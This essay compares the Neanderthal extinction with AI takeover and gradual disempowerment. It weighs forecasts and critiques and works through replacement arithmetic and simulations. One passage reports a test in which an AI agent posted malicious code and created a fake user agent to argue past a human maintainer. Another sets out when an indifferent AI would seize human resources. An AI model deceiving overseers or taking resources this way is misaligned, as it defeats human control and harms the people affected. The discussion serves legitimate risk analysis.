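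People have used the Neanderthals on both sides of online debates about AI takeover. One side argues that a stronger group might leave a weaker one alone because trade can take fewer resources than fighting, the weaker group will defend itself, and the stronger group has rivalries of its own. These reasons probably applied to modern humans in Europe, yet the Neanderthals died out, so the argument concludes that the same reasons may not protect people from AI. Opponents imagine living beside Neanderthals who could kill everyone, and doubt that those Neanderthals would want to, even if their values were quite different from ours.

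Sahlins and Osborne (2026) argue in *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'* that theories of the Neanderthal extinction often reflect the fears of the society that produced them. This is a reason to be wary of all these comparisons, since AI is an obvious candidate for the latest such fear.

### The case for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in 2025 for the slow scenario, in which AI improves step by step. Machines would become the more competitive choice for nearly everything society now needs people to do, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. People would lose control as a result, without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. *Position*, the version of the argument for a machine-learning conference, contrasts this with stories in which AI suddenly outmanoeuvres people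 or betrays them in a coordinated way.

The argument starts with why institutions serve people today. States depend on their citizens' work, so they have an incentive to look after them. Culture is similarly constrained, because a society whose beliefs stopped its members from working or staying alive would lose out to others. If AI does the work, both pressures weaken.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises how the losses would accumulate. People would lose jobs and then their role in economic decisions. AI-generated material would come to dominate culture and might exploit psychological weaknesses. Government would become efficient but leave citizens no real way to take part. Each loss would make the others harder to reverse, since people without economic importance have less political influence to regain it.

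Gradual displacement by AI need not look like a contest between people and machines. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants, and only later with AI working alone. The study treats reliance on a chatbot as harmful only when it distorts what people believe, value or do.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls gradual disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. People could meet both conditions while remaining numerous and well off, so a census would not detect the change. This is a large difference from the Neanderthals, whose disappearance archaeologists recognise by the absence of their bones and tools.

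### Objections to the gradual scenario

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that the economic part of the case is unconvincing. People would stop earning wages but would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality, in which only a few owners and officials keep control.

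The notes also discuss how those few could themselves lose power. Only dozens of people control the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most. If their AI is aligned (reliably does what they intend), it can warn them of what is coming and help them agree on a response. The notes include a guess that everyone losing power despite good alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

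*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* then tries to improve the scenario. It describes a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and AI that is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks. People who object on principle use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Even a small disadvantage has the same effect as defeating them if it persists for long enough.

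Kulveit and colleagues do not accept that alignment would solve the problem. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of them replied that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, they might fail to solve collective action problems, in which each party's best choice for itself leads to a bad result for all. For example, a company might understand the danger of handing decisions to AI and do it anyway, because a rival that did so first would take its customers.

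Jedlička objects that in this scenario feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In practice, people organise against changes they dislike, others organise in response, and countries adopt technology at different speeds. People also react to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and the expectation of very capable AI could likewise cause upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the AI exists. This is a good objection to the claim that the slide would be smooth, but it doesn't settle who would win the conflicts.

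### A takeover within three years

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, expects something much faster. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he predicted "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the definition he then gave. In a takeover, AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" on Earth as people do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

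Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continues as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports the figure for the next year alone. Christiano also told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that, without a slowdown, there is a 1 in 3 chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). The one-year figures are compatible because AI that could overthrow a government might not do so.

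In this scenario AI may actively deceive people, whereas gradual disempowerment does not require deception. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an example Christiano gave from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in the way, it created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the code was reasonable.

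Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats the two scenarios as successive phases. People first have to avoid losing control abruptly. If they succeed, they still have to keep control while AI becomes more capable and competitive than they are in almost everything, by a growing margin.

### Replacement without a decisive event

The Neanderthal record is good evidence for one idea behind the gradual scenario, that a replacement can be complete without a decisive event. The Mousterian ended thousands of years earlier in some regions than in others, so no single battle, epidemic or bad winter can have ended it everywhere.

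A small, steady advantage would be enough. Let p be the newcomers' share of the total population and s their growth advantage in each generation. After n generations, the ratio of newcomers to locals is:

p/(1 − p) = starting ratio × (1 + s)ⁿ

When the newcomers are 1 per cent of the population, the ratio is 1 to 99, and when they are 99 per cent it is 99 to 1. It therefore has to grow by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The number of generations this takes is:

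n = ln(9,801) / ln(1 + s)

The 2014 estimate of the continental overlap centres on about 4,000 years, or 148 generations of 27 years. To grow by a factor of 9,801 relative to Neanderthals in that time, modern humans would have needed an advantage of about 6 per cent per generation. If Neanderthal couples raised two surviving children on average, modern human couples would have needed to raise about 2.13, or one extra child for every eight couples. Over 1,400 years, the low estimate for France and northern Spain, they would have needed an advantage of about 19 per cent, or roughly two extra children for every five couples.

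This is an illustration, not a model of what happened. It assumes one mixed population in which one group has a constant advantage, but modern humans arrived from outside and may have entered land that was already empty.

In *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018) simulated the process with more geography, placing 50 Neanderthal bands and 50 modern human bands in a line. Each band had a 1 per cent chance of dying at every step, and a copy of a neighbouring band then replaced it. If the neighbours came from different populations, the modern human band was copied with a fixed probability. When that probability was 50 per cent, each population took over the whole line about half the time, but at 52 per cent the modern humans were virtually certain to do so. At 52 per cent they also rarely lost ground for long, whereas at 50 per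 cent the border moved back and forth, deep into both territories.

The simulation also gives a rough check on pace. When modern humans won 55 per cent of contests, replacement took about 50,000 steps. If those steps represent 10,000 years, the average band lasted 20 years. By chance alone, replacement took about 250,000 steps, which would mean that bands lasted only four years, too short for a child to grow up. Shultz and colleagues concluded that modern humans must have had some advantage. But most current estimates of the overlap are shorter than 10,000 years. If replacement took 4,000 years, bands would last only eight years even at 55 per cent, and modern humans would have to win about 62 or 63 per cent of contests for bands to last 20 years. The steady advantage may therefore have been larger than the simulation first suggests, unless migration or local abandonment accounted for much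 of the replacement.

The dates cannot show whether replacement was gentle or slow in each place. Even the best are uncertain by centuries, so a massacre, a single hungry winter and a century of peaceful decline would all produce the same radiocarbon results. The overlap across the continent could consist of many quick local replacements.

Population growth alone could not explain a very fast local replacement. For newcomers to go from 1 to 99 per cent of a valley's people in a century, the ratio of newcomers to locals would have to rise about twelvefold every generation. If anything like that happened, people must have moved in, moved out or been killed.

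### Does a long overlap leave time to respond?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could mostly wait and deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges. By then they would understand the problem much better, could use powerful AI to help, and would have very strong reasons to act if everyone was losing power. They would have none of these advantages in a sudden takeover.

Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped for thousands of years across Europe, but in a single valley the overlap may have lasted only a century, or about four generations. The local overlap is the better measure of how much time any group of Neanderthals had, because centuries of contact elsewhere did not help a group in Spain unless news of the newcomers reached it.

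Nobody alive at the time could have seen the continental trend. With an advantage of 6 per cent per generation, the newcomers' share grows fastest around the halfway point, and even then by only about 1.6 percentage points per generation. In a community of 100, that is one or two people, while chance differences in births and deaths would typically shift the balance by about five people. With a 19 per cent advantage, the share would move by nearly 10 points over a 60-year life, which an attentive person might notice locally. If replacement within each valley was instead quick, people there saw it clearly but could not have known that the same thing was happening across Europe.

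If Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian industry, they may have been copying modern humans. But that industry hardly outlasted the Mousterian, so copying would have gained them little time.

People today have statistics, newspapers and elections, so they are far better placed to notice a slow change, but displacement by AI may not be slow. How long a replacement takes depends on the advantage per cycle and the length of a cycle. A cycle is a human generation for biological populations, while developers improve AI in cycles of months. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. The table uses 3.6 months as one AI cycle.

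| Advantage per cycle | Cycles to go from 1 to 99% | With 27-year cycles | With 3.6-month cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.4% | 148 | 4,000 years | 44 years |
| 19.4% | 52 | 1,400 years | 16 years |
| 100% | 13 | 360 years | 4 years |

These figures are not forecasts, because METR measured what AI can do, not its share of jobs or decisions, and companies and governments may take years to adopt a system that already works. The table does show why we can't estimate from the length of the Neanderthal overlap how many years people would have before AI displaced them. An advantage that would take four thousand years to displace a population through births and deaths would take less than half a century with cycles this short.

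A steady advantage also gives little early warning. The newcomers stay below 10 per cent for the first quarter of the process and go from 10 to 90 per cent in roughly the next half. In the four-year case, AI would hold less than a tenth of whatever is at stake after one year and more than nine-tenths within another two years. If a legislature needed three years to pass a law, the length of tasks AI can complete would double ten times in that period, a thousandfold increase.

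Waiting is therefore riskier than the notes imply, even if they are right that a gradual problem is easier to understand. People would have to act together as well as notice the problem. Jedlička gives reasons to expect strong reactions, but also lists lock-in, the tendency of early choices to become hard to reverse, among the social forces that would shape the outcome.

### Pockets of survival

Some Neanderthal populations outlasted others by a long time. The Mousterian ended in Cantabria thousands of years before it ended on the French-Italian border, and if Zilhão is right about Cueva Antón, Neanderthals lived in south-eastern Spain until about 37,000 years ago. A refuge that lasted 3,000 years would have kept about 110 generations safe.

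None of the refuges was permanent, though, and the dates can't show that any of them still worked as a refuge once modern humans arrived. The late groups may have survived only because modern humans had not reached them yet. The small groups that lasted for millennia in the Cologne simulation of Iberia had no modern humans around them either. The record supports the idea that pockets can delay the end of a population, but not that they prevent it.

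A similar hope about AI is that systems that no longer need people might leave them alone. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers this objection to its argument that cooperation breaks down once AI neither needs people nor cares about them. It answers that people need land, food and energy, and that an AI that wants those resources could outbid them without attacking anyone. Rapid economic growth would shrink the share of resources that people need, but it would give an indifferent AI no reason to provide that share.

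The paper expresses the protection that remains as a condition. Apart from any concern for people's welfare, they are safe only while:

AI's dependence on people + AI's cost of conflict > the share of resources people need

Suppose the resources people need are worth 5 units to AI. If AI took them by force, it would lose 3 units in the conflict and 4 more by doing without people. It would lose 7 units to gain 5, so it has a reason to hold back. If AI later learns to do everything for itself, it would lose only the 3 units from the conflict, and taking the resources would become worthwhile. Remote or well-defended communities could increase AI's losses from conflict, but they would have to keep those losses above the value of what they hold for as long as AI kept improving.

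The condition does not apply to AI that cares about people, so the argument depends heavily on whether alignment succeeds. Aligning AI with its owners might not be enough to keep everyone else safe. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* applies the same reasoning to a world in which a few people control the AI, a concentration of power that critics of gradual disempowerment consider more likely. Everyone else's safety then depends on how much those few care about them.

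Neanderthal ancestry also survived through children who grew up among modern humans. Teams of people and AI are the nearest equivalent, but they leave no descendants who inherit from both.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most hopeful difference is that people are building AI themselves, whereas Neanderthals had no say in whether modern humans would exist. Governments could still decide how far AI development should go. Aguirre proposes hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, which officials could enforce because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who describes technology as an open door that people can choose whether to go through. People can also see AI coming, and forecasting displacement can help them prevent it.

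Other differences make AI more dangerous than the comparison implies. A modern human took about 15 or 20 years to grow up and learn to hunt. Developers can copy a trained AI as many times as their hardware allows, and every copy has all of its skills from the start. An improvement to one copy can reach all the others without waiting for a new generation. Distance also offers less protection, because a company can release a new system in most countries on the same day, whereas modern humans took thousands of years to cross Europe.

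The gap in ability between AI and humans may also be much wider than the gap between modern humans and Neanderthals. *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* (Cottier, 2026) describes a study that estimated the size of Neanderthal brain regions from the inner surfaces of skulls and found that several overlapped in size with those of modern humans. Brain size is an indirect guide to intelligence, but the result undermines the popular story that a clever species replaced a dull one. If the two were about equally intelligent, the Neanderthal case shows that a population can disappear without being outsmarted, but it provides no evidence of what happens when one side is far more intelligent.

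Researchers disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared. Shultz and colleagues list proposed modern human advantages in thinking, hunting, diet, cooperation, speech, and birth and death rates. They point out that hundreds of tiny differences could add up to an advantage that might leave no archaeological trace. Others have shown that migration could have replaced the Neanderthals without any such advantage, although Shultz and colleagues suspect that a higher rate of successful migration is itself an advantage.

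If the regional dates are right and Cantabria, southern Italy and Belgium were empty when modern humans settled them, local competition did not remove the last Neanderthals there, so these regions are poor examples of one kind of intelligence displacing another.
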